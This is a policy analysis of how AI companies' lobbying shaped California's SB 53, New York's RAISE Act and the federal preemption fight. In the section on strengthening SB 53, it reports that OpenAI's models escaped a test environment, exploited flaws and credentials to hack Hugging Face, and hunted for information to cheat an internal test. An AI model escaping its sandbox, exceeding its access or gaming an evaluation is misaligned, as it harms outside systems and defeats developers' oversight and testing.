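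Dixon also asked why the large platforms had not taken a position on SB 53. Wiener said he could not speak for them, even when she pointed out that he had met with them. The revenue threshold could explain their silence in at least three ways.

The threshold could have split the opposition by satisfying start-ups and their investors. If it did, the investors should have dropped out, leaving only the large companies opposed. Y Combinator's absence from the 2025 register fits this explanation, but Andreessen Horowitz remained critical while OpenAI and Meta became friendlier. The threshold did not immediately satisfy OpenAI either. Nearly four weeks after Wiener agreed to the $100 million version, the company was still asking Newsom to let developers comply through other frameworks.

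A better explanation is that the threshold removed the opponents' most sympathetic argument. In 2024 the business coalition warned that a bill aimed at large developers would hurt small ones. By September 2025, three of the main trade groups were complaining that SB 53 was too lenient on small developers, and Dixon had a similar worry. A large company that attacked the bill in public would have found it harder to claim to be protecting start-ups. This could explain why OpenAI and Meta stayed quiet, but not why they later praised the law. The threshold also cannot explain all of the softening, because opponents had tied much of their concern about start-ups to liability, and Wiener added the revenue test only a week after he introduced the disclosure rules without that liability.

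The remaining possibility is that large companies accepted the duties because their rivals would have them too. Encode AI and Senator Scott Wiener's office promoted SB 53 in July as a way to level the playing field, and Anthropic used the same phrase in its letter of support. Amodei argued that if his company could meet such standards while growing quickly and making a profit, other large companies could too, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

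Equal duties may explain why Anthropic supported the law, but not why it would want a high revenue threshold, which lets a rival with little revenue train an equally powerful model with fewer obligations. Anthropic nevertheless endorsed a threshold five times the figure it had mentioned in July. It told the Assembly committee that the exempted companies were "less likely to develop powerful models", but SB 53's lighter duties apply only to companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one.

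## How did the prospect of federal preemption affect company positions?

The poor prospects for federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, probably made a mild state law more attractive to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both preferred a national standard, and a California law that other states copied was the nearest substitute. But trade groups kept opposing SB 53 despite the same prospects, and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 when Congress was no closer to passing a frontier safety law. The poor prospects for preemption therefore mattered mainly because companies could already tolerate SB 53.

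### What can override a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can say in a statute that it preempts state law, or a court can infer preemption, for example where a company could not obey both laws. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law through regulations, but only with powers Congress has given them.

A president alone can't preempt state law. An executive order instructs federal officials, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained.

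An order can still put pressure on states through lawsuits and federal money. The Justice Department can ask a court to strike down a state law because it conflicts with federal rules or violates the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against or excessively burdening interstate trade. Agencies can also try to withhold grants from states with laws the president dislikes, which leaves the laws in force but makes them expensive to keep. Either method can take years and may fail, and companies have to comply in the meantime.

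### From SB 1047 to the moratorium

In August 2024, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener about SB 1047. Kwon argued for federal AI policies over "a patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill could slow progress and drive companies out of California, according to *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*. Wiener replied that the bill asked large laboratories to do what they had already committed to.

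The weakness in Kwon's argument was that California had no federal frontier safety law to defer to. The letter could have come from a company that sincerely wanted such a law, or from one that found it convenient to leave the question to a Congress that was unlikely to act.

In its March 2025 proposals for President Trump's AI action plan, OpenAI urged the federal government to preempt state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation". Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) counted more than 781 AI bills pending in state legislatures, all of which preemption could have made pointless.

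Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The threat of preemption had not stopped New York's legislature from passing the RAISE Act less than three weeks earlier, while Congress was still considering the moratorium.

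Wiener turned SB 53 into a general disclosure bill eight days after the Senate vote. He presented the change as a response to the Working Group's report, so the timing does not show that the vote prompted it. But after the vote, companies could no longer hope, as they could in June, that Congress would make any California law irrelevant for a decade. They had to assume that a law Newsom signed would take effect.

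Transformer linked the industry's complaints about conflicting state laws that summer to the fact that the moratorium was "for now at least, dead".

### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

Six weeks after the moratorium failed, OpenAI proposed a way for California to regulate without adding another set of rules. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that the state treat companies as compliant if they signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for national security risks.

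OpenAI was well placed to benefit because it had announced the week before that it intended to sign the EU code, and it had already committed to working with CAISI. Lehane offered to make OpenAI the first company to sign up to a "California Approach" built on those standards.

He gave two main reasons. The first was that CAISI and the EU code could support tests that a state could not carry out itself, which needed sensitive information and national security expertise. The second was that inconsistent state rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. In a post published with the letter, OpenAI (2025) compared such rules to making aerospace companies follow different state rules during the Space Race.

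The point about expertise is a good reason to leave classified testing to the federal government, but a weaker reason to excuse companies from SB 53, which did not ask California to test models. Accepting the EU code in place of SB 53 could have left the public knowing less about how companies managed their risks, since the code's signatories did not have to publish their frameworks in full.

In the letter, Lehane wrote that California was most effective when it "sets the path for other states and countries", and he wanted it to create a national model. He never named SB 53, and he did not reject state regulation outright. This was a change from March, when OpenAI had asked the federal government to preempt state laws.

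#### The federal-equivalence clause

SB 53's clause on equivalent federal rules partly resembles Lehane's proposal, as the table below shows.

| | OpenAI's request | SB 53's clause |
|---|---|---|
| **What can replace California's rules** | The EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency | Federal laws, regulations or guidance approved by the Office of Emergency Services |
| **Which duties it can satisfy** | California's requirements for frontier developers generally | Incident reporting only |
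| **How strict it must be** | No minimum given | Substantially equivalent to California's rules, or stricter |
| **What the developer must do** | Sign | Tell the state it will use the federal route, then meet the federal standard |

A company that signed the EU code and then ignored it might have satisfied OpenAI's version. Under SB 53, a developer that chooses to comply through a federal standard also violates California law if it breaks that standard.

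The resemblance does not prove that OpenAI's letter caused the clause. Wiener was negotiating with several opponents that summer, largely in private. He could have written the clause without the letter, to spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. If he borrowed the idea from OpenAI, he left out most of what the company wanted.

The clause had little immediate value, since Congress had not passed a reporting rule for the office to approve. But the clause made SB 53 easier to fit into a later federal system. That may be why, when Newsom signed the law, OpenAI called it a path towards "harmonization" with federal policy.

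### The executive order of December 2025

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn. Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to attach it to the annual defence bill but gave up in early December. In November, CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue he expected from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends heavily on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

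On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. *Trump tries to block state AI laws himself* described it as an attempt to do through federal agencies what Congress had declined to do. The order, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. It gave several agencies instructions:

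- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies had to consider making grants conditional on a state not passing or not enforcing conflicting AI laws.
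- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

Trump also asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The draft had to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI, but he did not exempt frontier safety laws.

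The order named Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination but not SB 53 or the RAISE Act, though two of its instructions could still have affected them. Commerce had to flag laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and both bills depended on disclosure. The FCC's standard could also have overlapped with much of what the bills required. S&P Global reported on a letter in which Evans and Langworthy named the RAISE Act as a target and argued that it made New York a "de facto national regulator".

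Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the executive order. She had agreed with legislators to align the bill with SB 53, but the order can't explain why she wanted that, because she had held the bill since the summer and her negotiations with legislators began before the order. The order did give companies a reason to stay quiet about New York's law and wait to see whether the federal government would challenge it.

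### What became of the order

The administration carried out the order slowly. Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, announced the task force on 9 January 2026. But Commerce missed its 11 March deadline to publish a list of onerous laws, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list was still unpublished. This also delayed the FCC, which had 90 days from the list's publication to begin work on a disclosure standard.

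The threat to broadband money also stalled. The order concerned funds left over for purposes other than building networks. At the end of September, a bipartisan group of senators was still pressing Commerce for guidance on how states could use them (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Without that guidance, states could hardly judge what a safety law might cost them.

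The FTC got somewhat further, voting 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly preempt laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but in May, before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a version based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even without a ruling, the lawsuits may have added to the pressure on Colorado to rewrite its law. But that law dealt with discrimination, so its fate is weak evidence of whether SB 53 would survive a challenge.

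In October the Justice Department merged the task force into a new body whose work includes coordinating cases against criminals and foreign governments that misuse AI. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reported that the new body took over the old one's staff and open matters. The department could therefore still sue states.

### Where preemption stood in late 2026

Congress had not passed a preemption law by the end of November 2026. On 20 March, the White House published a legislative framework and called on Congress to enact it by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, proposed a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3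 years*).

They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It covered only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in SB 53. It would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still have protected minors and regulated businesses that use AI.

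The bill's prospects changed when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's midterm elections. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that replaced the bar on state obligations with "floor preemption", under which federal rules apply in every state and states can add stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited Politico's report that Trahan might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the change.

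A federal floor would give companies less than they wanted, because states could still set stricter standards. But a federal law barring stricter state rules would have to pass a Democratic Congress, and Trump could veto a law that allowed them. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, predicted that the new Congress would press for frontier safety legislation but said divided government made its scope and timing uncertain.

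CCIA had already softened its language. Its president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake" was not really the objective, and that the question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to even a three-year pause, which he called "a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reported that EPIC's Alan Butler wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Schruers and Butler could both accept a single standard but would disagree about how strict it should be.

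### Did companies shape state laws or wait for Washington?

If federal preemption looked unlikely, companies may have seen value in shaping a mild state law, because other states or Congress might copy it. If it looked likely, they could have stayed silent or kept opposing state bills while waiting for federal law to override state laws. The table below compares what companies did with how likely preemption looked at the time.

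| Period | Outlook for preemption | What companies did |
|---|---|---|
| **August 2024** | No federal law close to passing | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and called for federal rules |
| **March–June 2025** | Moratorium possible | OpenAI asked the White House to preempt state laws |
| **July–September 2025** | Moratorium defeated | Trade groups objected to SB 53; OpenAI asked for a national model; Anthropic endorsed SB 53 |
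| **December 2025** | Executive order, but no statute | OpenAI and Anthropic backed the New York deal |
| **May–September 2026** | Bills in Congress, but no statute | OpenAI backed audits in Illinois and stronger rules in California |

OpenAI's conduct in 2025 is consistent with the idea that companies try to shape state laws when preemption looks unlikely. In March, it asked the federal government to override state laws. In August, after the moratorium had failed, it asked California to lead the other states. Anthropic likewise endorsed SB 53 rather than wait for federal rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that federal inaction gave California "huge influence" over national AI policy.

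That idea does not explain 2024 by itself. Congress was not close to passing a frontier safety law then either, yet OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and did not try to make it a national model. The content of the bills probably explains the difference. A company gains from spreading a state law only if it finds the law acceptable, and few developers would have wanted other states to copy a release ban and new liability. Companies could also hope for more from Congress in 2024, before they asked it for preemption and lost by 98 votes.

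Some evidence suggests that companies wait for a federal law when preemption looks likely. When Newsom signed SB 53, Andreessen Horowitz called its talks with Congress encouraging and kept criticising the state law. But it had also disliked SB 1047, so the hope of a federal law may only have given it another reason to hold its position.

December 2025 should have been a better test of whether companies wait for federal action, because the executive order raised the chance that the federal government would challenge New York's law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the deal anyway, but their support is only slight evidence that companies don't wait. They may have expected the order to achieve little, or decided that a near-copy of SB 53 would add too little burden to justify waiting.

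The trade groups' position is harder to explain. They knew as well as OpenAI did that the moratorium had failed, but CCIA still asked Newsom to veto SB 53. This may be because they lobby on every kind of state AI law. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and only a small share concerned frontier safety. A state law that settled the rules for a few large developers would have done little about the other bills, and might have encouraged more states to legislate.

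### Why it mattered that New York copied California

A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so it can't easily follow a different safety rule in each state. If California allows a release and New York forbids it, the developer has to withhold the model from New York, change it for everyone or risk a lawsuit. New York's rule could affect customers in California who had no say in it.

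The release ban in the RAISE Act as passed could have created this conflict. Removing it let a company use largely the same framework in both states, with the same definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk. Schruers later named differing definitions as one of the industry's worries about state laws.

The California and New York laws did not have to match exactly. New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents adds only a small burden, because a company can usually satisfy both states by reporting to both within 72 hours. Faster reporting could not have resolved the conflict over the release ban.

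The amended RAISE Act also made SB 53 a more credible national model. Before December 2025, a legislator in a third state could have treated SB 53 as one state's experiment. Afterwards, companies could point to two large states with nearly the same rules and ask the next one to follow. This helped companies whether or not Congress acted, because other states could copy the two laws and Congress could use them as a starting text.

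### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

By May 2026, Lehane had told Politico that OpenAI's strategy was "reverse federalism", in which enough large states pass similar laws to create something close to a national standard. Gizmodo described the aim more critically, as making the patchwork of state rules as favourable as possible across the country.

Lehane counted California and New York as early successes, though this was partly hindsight, since OpenAI had not endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. The phrase is good evidence of what OpenAI was doing in 2026, but weaker evidence of its reasons in September 2025. The August letter, in which Lehane had already asked California to create a national model, is better evidence of those reasons.

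OpenAI set out the policy in full on 15 July 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that the country would be best served by a national framework, but that states could create a "de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirrored one another. He named three elements they should share:

- a safety framework, with published risk assessments for frontier models
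- reports of serious safety incidents
- independent audits.

He argued that California had supplied the disclosure rules, New York had shown that another state could adopt them, and Illinois had added the audits. In 2025 he had asked California to accept membership in other frameworks in place of its own requirements, but now he wanted several states to impose similar requirements.

Lehane still wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models, as he had in 2025. He also hoped Congress would build on the state laws, which he thought would make a single national system easier to establish. He called Obernolte and Trahan's proposal "a productive step forward". OpenAI was therefore doing what both opposing predictions describe, shaping state laws while working for a federal one.

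The policy both encourages and limits states. Lehane warned of "policy creep" if states added provisions beyond the shared elements, and said states should not manage significant national security risks. A common legislative model can persuade a reluctant state to pass a law, but it also gives companies an argument against a state that wants to go further. Duplicate rules waste money that companies could spend on safety, but a stricter rule is not a duplicate and sometimes addresses a danger that the model overlooked.

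### The call to strengthen SB 53

Five weeks later, OpenAI asked California to go further. In July 2026, its own models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente*, the models used a previously unknown server flaw to reach the internet, then used other flaws and login credentials to look for information that would help them cheat on an internal test.

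The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the hack did not trigger any disclosure rule. This is partly because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that breaks into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone can fall outside that part of the definition.

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team called SB 53 an "important foundation for frontier AI safety" and asked California to amend it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wanted the law to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation" for potentially serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout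 a model's development.

SB 53 lets large developers decide how to handle the risks of models they use internally. OpenAI's proposal would require monitoring, including before a model is finished.

Press reports disagreed about how large a reversal this was. Engadget called it "a surprising 180", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Diario TI considered it a change of emphasis, since the August 2025 letter had not mentioned the bill. The public record is closer to Diario TI's view, because OpenAI never registered opposition to SB 53, though it may have objected in private. The reversal from OpenAI's position on SB 1047 is much clearer.

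OpenAI had reasons beyond safety to want the change. It said its new safeguards had required "substantial engineering work" and had delayed its research, and a law could impose similar work and delays on competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could act as a "moat" protecting established companies from smaller ones, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

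Kimura's warning depends on who would have to comply. Most small developers would be exempt if the new rules applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold. They would face the cost only if California extended the monitoring to smaller companies or later lowered the threshold. The burden would be greatest for a competitor just above the threshold.

The proposal also fit poorly with reverse federalism. If California adopted it alone, its law would no longer match New York's, a kind of mismatch Lehane had warned about in July. OpenAI could resolve this by persuading other states or Congress to adopt the same change. Lehane had listed strong security standards in July among the rules he wanted from Congress, so the August request brought part of his federal proposal to California first.

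In September OpenAI backed four more California bills while asking Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. One of the bills would require AI models to follow federal screening standards meant to prevent biological threats, with California enforcing the requirement.

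## How far did company lobbying shape the final texts?

Company lobbying narrowed all three texts, though companies and their trade groups also lost on several demands. The evidence is clearest for SB 1047, because Anthropic put its requests in writing and Wiener publicly said he had accepted some of them. For SB 53, an Assembly committee recorded that amendments had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, but not who had asked for which change. In New York, OpenAI lobbied Governor Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53, and she proposed a text that matched SB 53 almost word for word, though she may have wanted this for her own reasons.

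The best evidence that a company influenced a text is a request it made before the change, combined with an admission from whoever made the change that the request prompted it. Timing alone proves little, because companies, advocates and governors' staff often asked for changes in the same weeks. A legislator may also make concessions to win a governor's signature, whatever the companies want.

### August 2024: Anthropic's letter and SB 1047

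Wiener amended SB 1047 about three weeks after Anthropic's letter of 23 July. According to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, he wrote that the amendments did not reflect "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic" but that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". This is the most direct acknowledgement of a company's influence in the three rounds.

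Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* traced one change specifically to Anthropic: the Attorney General lost the power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. Other changes had several backers. Andreessen Horowitz, which wanted to defeat the bill, and Anthropic, which was negotiating over it, both objected to the perjury penalty. Calvin, who worked for a sponsor, also credited conversations with academics and open-source developers.

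Amodei told Newsom that the amended SB 1047 was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The table below compares Anthropic's main requests with SB 1047 as passed and with SB 53.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **No new state division for frontier models** | Division dropped, but another agency took some of its powers | No new division |
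| **Before any harm, enforce only publication, honesty, following the protocol and imminent dangers** | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions at any time | Fines for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken commitments |
| **15 days to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| **Whistleblower rules for employees, not contractors** | Contractors covered | Contractors not covered |
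| **No duty on cloud companies to check customers** | Duty kept | No such duty |
| **Liability after a catastrophe, linked to the quality of the protocol** | Adopted | No new liability |

Anthropic had promised to support SB 1047 only if Wiener made all of its changes. He made some of them, and Anthropic responded with a cautious letter saying that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company had also predicted that its changes could broaden support, because it blamed much of the opposition on provisions that had little to do with safety. Support did not broaden in August. OpenAI came out against the bill, and on 19 August House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design. This did not fairly test Anthropic's prediction, however, because Wiener had left out several of the changes.

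SB 53 matches Anthropic's 2024 letter more closely than SB 1047 did on every row of the table except liability. It also requires developers to keep unredacted copies of their published documents for five years, the period Anthropic had suggested for safety protocols. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" on SB 53. That phrase could cover anything from explaining how developers test models to proposing wording.

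The resemblance suggests that Anthropic may have influenced those parts of SB 53, but it does not prove that the company wrote them. Wiener had just lost a stricter bill and had his own reasons to choose longer deadlines and narrower enforcement. He also kept contractors in SB 53 until September 2025, more than a year after Anthropic had asked him to leave them out of SB 1047, so the letter does not explain why he removed them when he did.

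### What the Working Group advised

Newsom's Working Group published its final report on 17 June 2025. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Senator Scott Wiener's office acknowledged that the report did not endorse any specific bill, but presented SB 53 as drawing on the report's principle of "trust, but verify".

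The group argued for transparency because developers know more than anyone else about their own models' risks. It compared developers with tobacco companies, which had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer. If developers had to share such information, governments and outside experts could base their decisions on better evidence. The group also recommended a system in which developers must report incidents and users may.

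The advice in the Working Group's report helps explain why Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill three weeks later. He could present the new duties as the recommendations of experts Newsom had chosen, which made the bill harder for Newsom to veto. Company lobbying may also have influenced the change, but the report is enough to explain it.

The report cannot explain some of Wiener's other choices. He deleted the audit requirement even though the group favoured independent evaluation. He also added a revenue threshold in July and raised it in September, despite the group's warning against using company size to decide whom to regulate.

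Supporters and opponents both quoted the report selectively. In its letter of support, Anthropic told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 carried out "trust but verify" through disclosure. The bill had just lost the audits that would have provided some of the verification. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet quoted the warning about company size. They also claimed that the report warned against the "level of disclosure" involved in sending summaries of risks from internally used models to the state. But the passage they quoted only urged care with "specific details about concrete vulnerabilities" before wider disclosure. The summaries are confidential, so the passage gives the objection little support.

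### September 2025: narrowing SB 53

The July version passed the committee 10–0 and went to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills reach the full Assembly. SB 53 was one of about 260 bills waiting there. The San Francisco Public Press reported that the bill emerged on 29 August with a weakening amendment, and that Wiener's amendments of 5 September made dozens more additions and deletions.

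When the bill returned to the privacy committee, the committee's staff wrote that Wiener had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns" and listed the changes. The staff work for the legislature, and the committee had approved the earlier version, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate what opponents had won. Their statement is strong evidence that opposition shaped the final text as a whole, but weaker evidence about any single change, because they did not identify who had asked for each one.

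The table below sets the main changes beside what is known about who wanted them and what the Working Group had advised.

| Change to the July version | Evidence of who wanted it | Working Group's advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Audits deleted** | The committee names nobody | Favoured independent evaluation |
| **Revenue threshold raised to $500 million** | Politico: partly the technology industry | Cautioned against thresholds based on company size |
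| **Contractors lose whistleblower protection** | Encode: AI companies pressed for narrower protection | Favoured protecting contractors |
| **Theft of model weights reportable only if it causes death or injury** | The committee names nobody | Wanted incident reports to build up evidence |
| **Assessments of internal risks become confidential** | Trade groups had concerns about secrecy and security | Wanted oversight of internal use, but care with details of vulnerabilities |
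| **Attorney General can no longer adjust who is covered** | The committee names nobody; Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update the rules | Wanted a way to update the thresholds |
| **Maximum fine cut to $1 million** | Trade groups still called it excessive | The committee cites no advice on amounts |

The best-documented change is to whistleblower protection. The San Francisco Public Press reported that letters in the legislature's files show opponents objected strongly to the early drafts. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm if insiders revealed trade secrets or caused bad publicity. Between 2 and 5 September, the bill's protections shrank from covering employees, contractors, board members and others to only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. Encode disagreed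 with the companies on this point but still supported the resulting bill, so Gandhi had little reason to invent the pressure.

The evidence on the revenue threshold is less clear. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom’s Tech Ties with AI Bill*, citing Politico, reported that Wiener had introduced the lighter duties for companies with revenue below $500 million partly at the technology industry's request. But the Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet objected to any test based on company size. The request may have come from companies or investors outside these groups. The groups may also have preferred a higher threshold to a lower one, once it was clear that Wiener would keep some test.

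After the Working Group reported, Wiener sent several AI companies a letter asking for "feedback and suggestions to improve this bill", according to Politico. Mebust said the later changes came from discussions among the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, and confirmed that Wiener had talked to TechNet. Four days after the bill passed, Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall many of the details. His staff said they were "unable to answer" when the newspaper asked who had been involved in particular edits.

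Not all of the changes weakened SB 53. The July version defined a catastrophe as the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, and the September amendments lowered that threshold to 50. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, had challenged Wiener at a hearing, saying that 100 "seems like a lot". The evidence that she influenced the threshold is better than the evidence linking any company to the deletion of audits, because her objection is public and came before the change.

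### What the trade groups asked for and did not get

Wiener did not change SB 53 again after the trade groups' joint letter of September 2025, so he refused everything they were still asking for. That included a test based on a model's risk, limits on responsibility for modified models, at least 60 days to correct a violation and penalties only for material failures. The groups also wanted:

- **Stronger secrecy.** They did not want developers to have to justify what they redact, and called three-monthly summaries of internal risks unnecessary.
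- **No separate whistleblower rules.** They argued that existing state and federal law already protects employees who report lawbreaking or unsafe working conditions, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective a standard.
- **More flexible incident reports.** They said a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days.

The 60-day period for fixing violations would have weakened the law considerably. Depending on when the 60 days began, a developer that missed the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident could have sent the report two months late without paying a penalty. Such a period makes more sense for harmless mistakes that take minutes to fix, such as a missing contact address.

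In some of their complaints, the groups overlooked flexibility already in the bill. A large developer can propose another reasonable schedule instead of reporting on internal risks every three months. A developer that learns more after reporting an incident can file an amended report, so it does not need all the facts within 15 days. The complaint about modified models was stronger, because SB 53 does not clearly specify when a developer's responsibility ends.

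The groups won a narrower bill, but not the changes they said they needed to drop their opposition. The clearest example is the whistleblower section, which they wanted removed entirely. Wiener kept it but sharply reduced who could use it.

### December 2025: Hochul's draft

Hochul began the New York negotiations with a draft that crossed out the entire RAISE Act and replaced it with language from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that City & State had obtained the draft, and described the new wording as "nearly verbatim". Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) was also based on the document, and Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* cited two people who had reviewed it.

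Legislators at first considered the draft too weak to accept, while Hochul treated it as her best offer. The eventual compromise kept SB 53 as its base, but legislators won back three things, Route Fifty reported:

- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, not 15 days, and cannot wait until they are certain that one has occurred.
- Safety plans must explain how a developer "handles" risks, where California's law asks how it "approaches" them, and must describe its measures in detail.
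- A new state office will oversee the law, with broader authority than any California agency has under SB 53.

State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, called the result "the strongest law in the country". His co-sponsor, Alex Bores, said they had shown that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety". The gains were real, though both sponsors had reason to present the compromise as a victory. The difference between "handles" and "approaches" might matter in court, because a company could describe its approach to a risk without committing to any particular safeguard.

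The 72-hour deadline matters less than it seems because the deal also reduced what developers have to report. The June text would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Gounardes's office said it had written that provision to close a loophole in California's bill. The compromise restored the loophole, so developers have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

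The San Francisco Public Press (2026) found that New York needed to copy only 12 lines from SB 53 to make that change. The newspaper concluded that both states had turned an early warning system into "post-disaster documentation". This slightly overstates the change, because only three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53's definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt.

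The copied lines also show how a concession in one state can spread to another. Whoever persuaded Wiener to limit reports of stolen weights in September did not have to persuade Hochul separately in December, because New York copied the limit along with the rest of California's text.

Hochul wrote in her signing memo that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She had asked for "certain clarifications" on which dangers companies would have to report. The amendment that followed was 455 lines long, more than twice the length of the law it replaced.

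### Did lobbying persuade Hochul?

The technology trade groups NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. But OpenAI and Leading the Future lobbied her to align it with SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press reported. Leading the Future is a political fundraising group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

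Hochul gave OpenAI and Leading the Future nearly everything they asked for but refused to veto the bill. This is the best available evidence from the New York bargaining that company lobbying mattered, because the request was specific and her draft matched it. But she could have chosen California's text without any prompting if she wanted neither to veto a popular bill nor to sign it unchanged. That text was already law in the state where most of the affected companies are based, and another Democratic governor had defended it.

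The bill's sponsors blamed lobbying. Bores attributed the rewrite to pressure from large technology companies, according to Fox News. He was running for Congress at the time, and Leading the Future was campaigning against him, so the accusation also suited his campaign. Gounardes said that he and his colleagues had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. But he was describing pressure on legislators, and neither sponsor could know for certain why the governor had taken her position.

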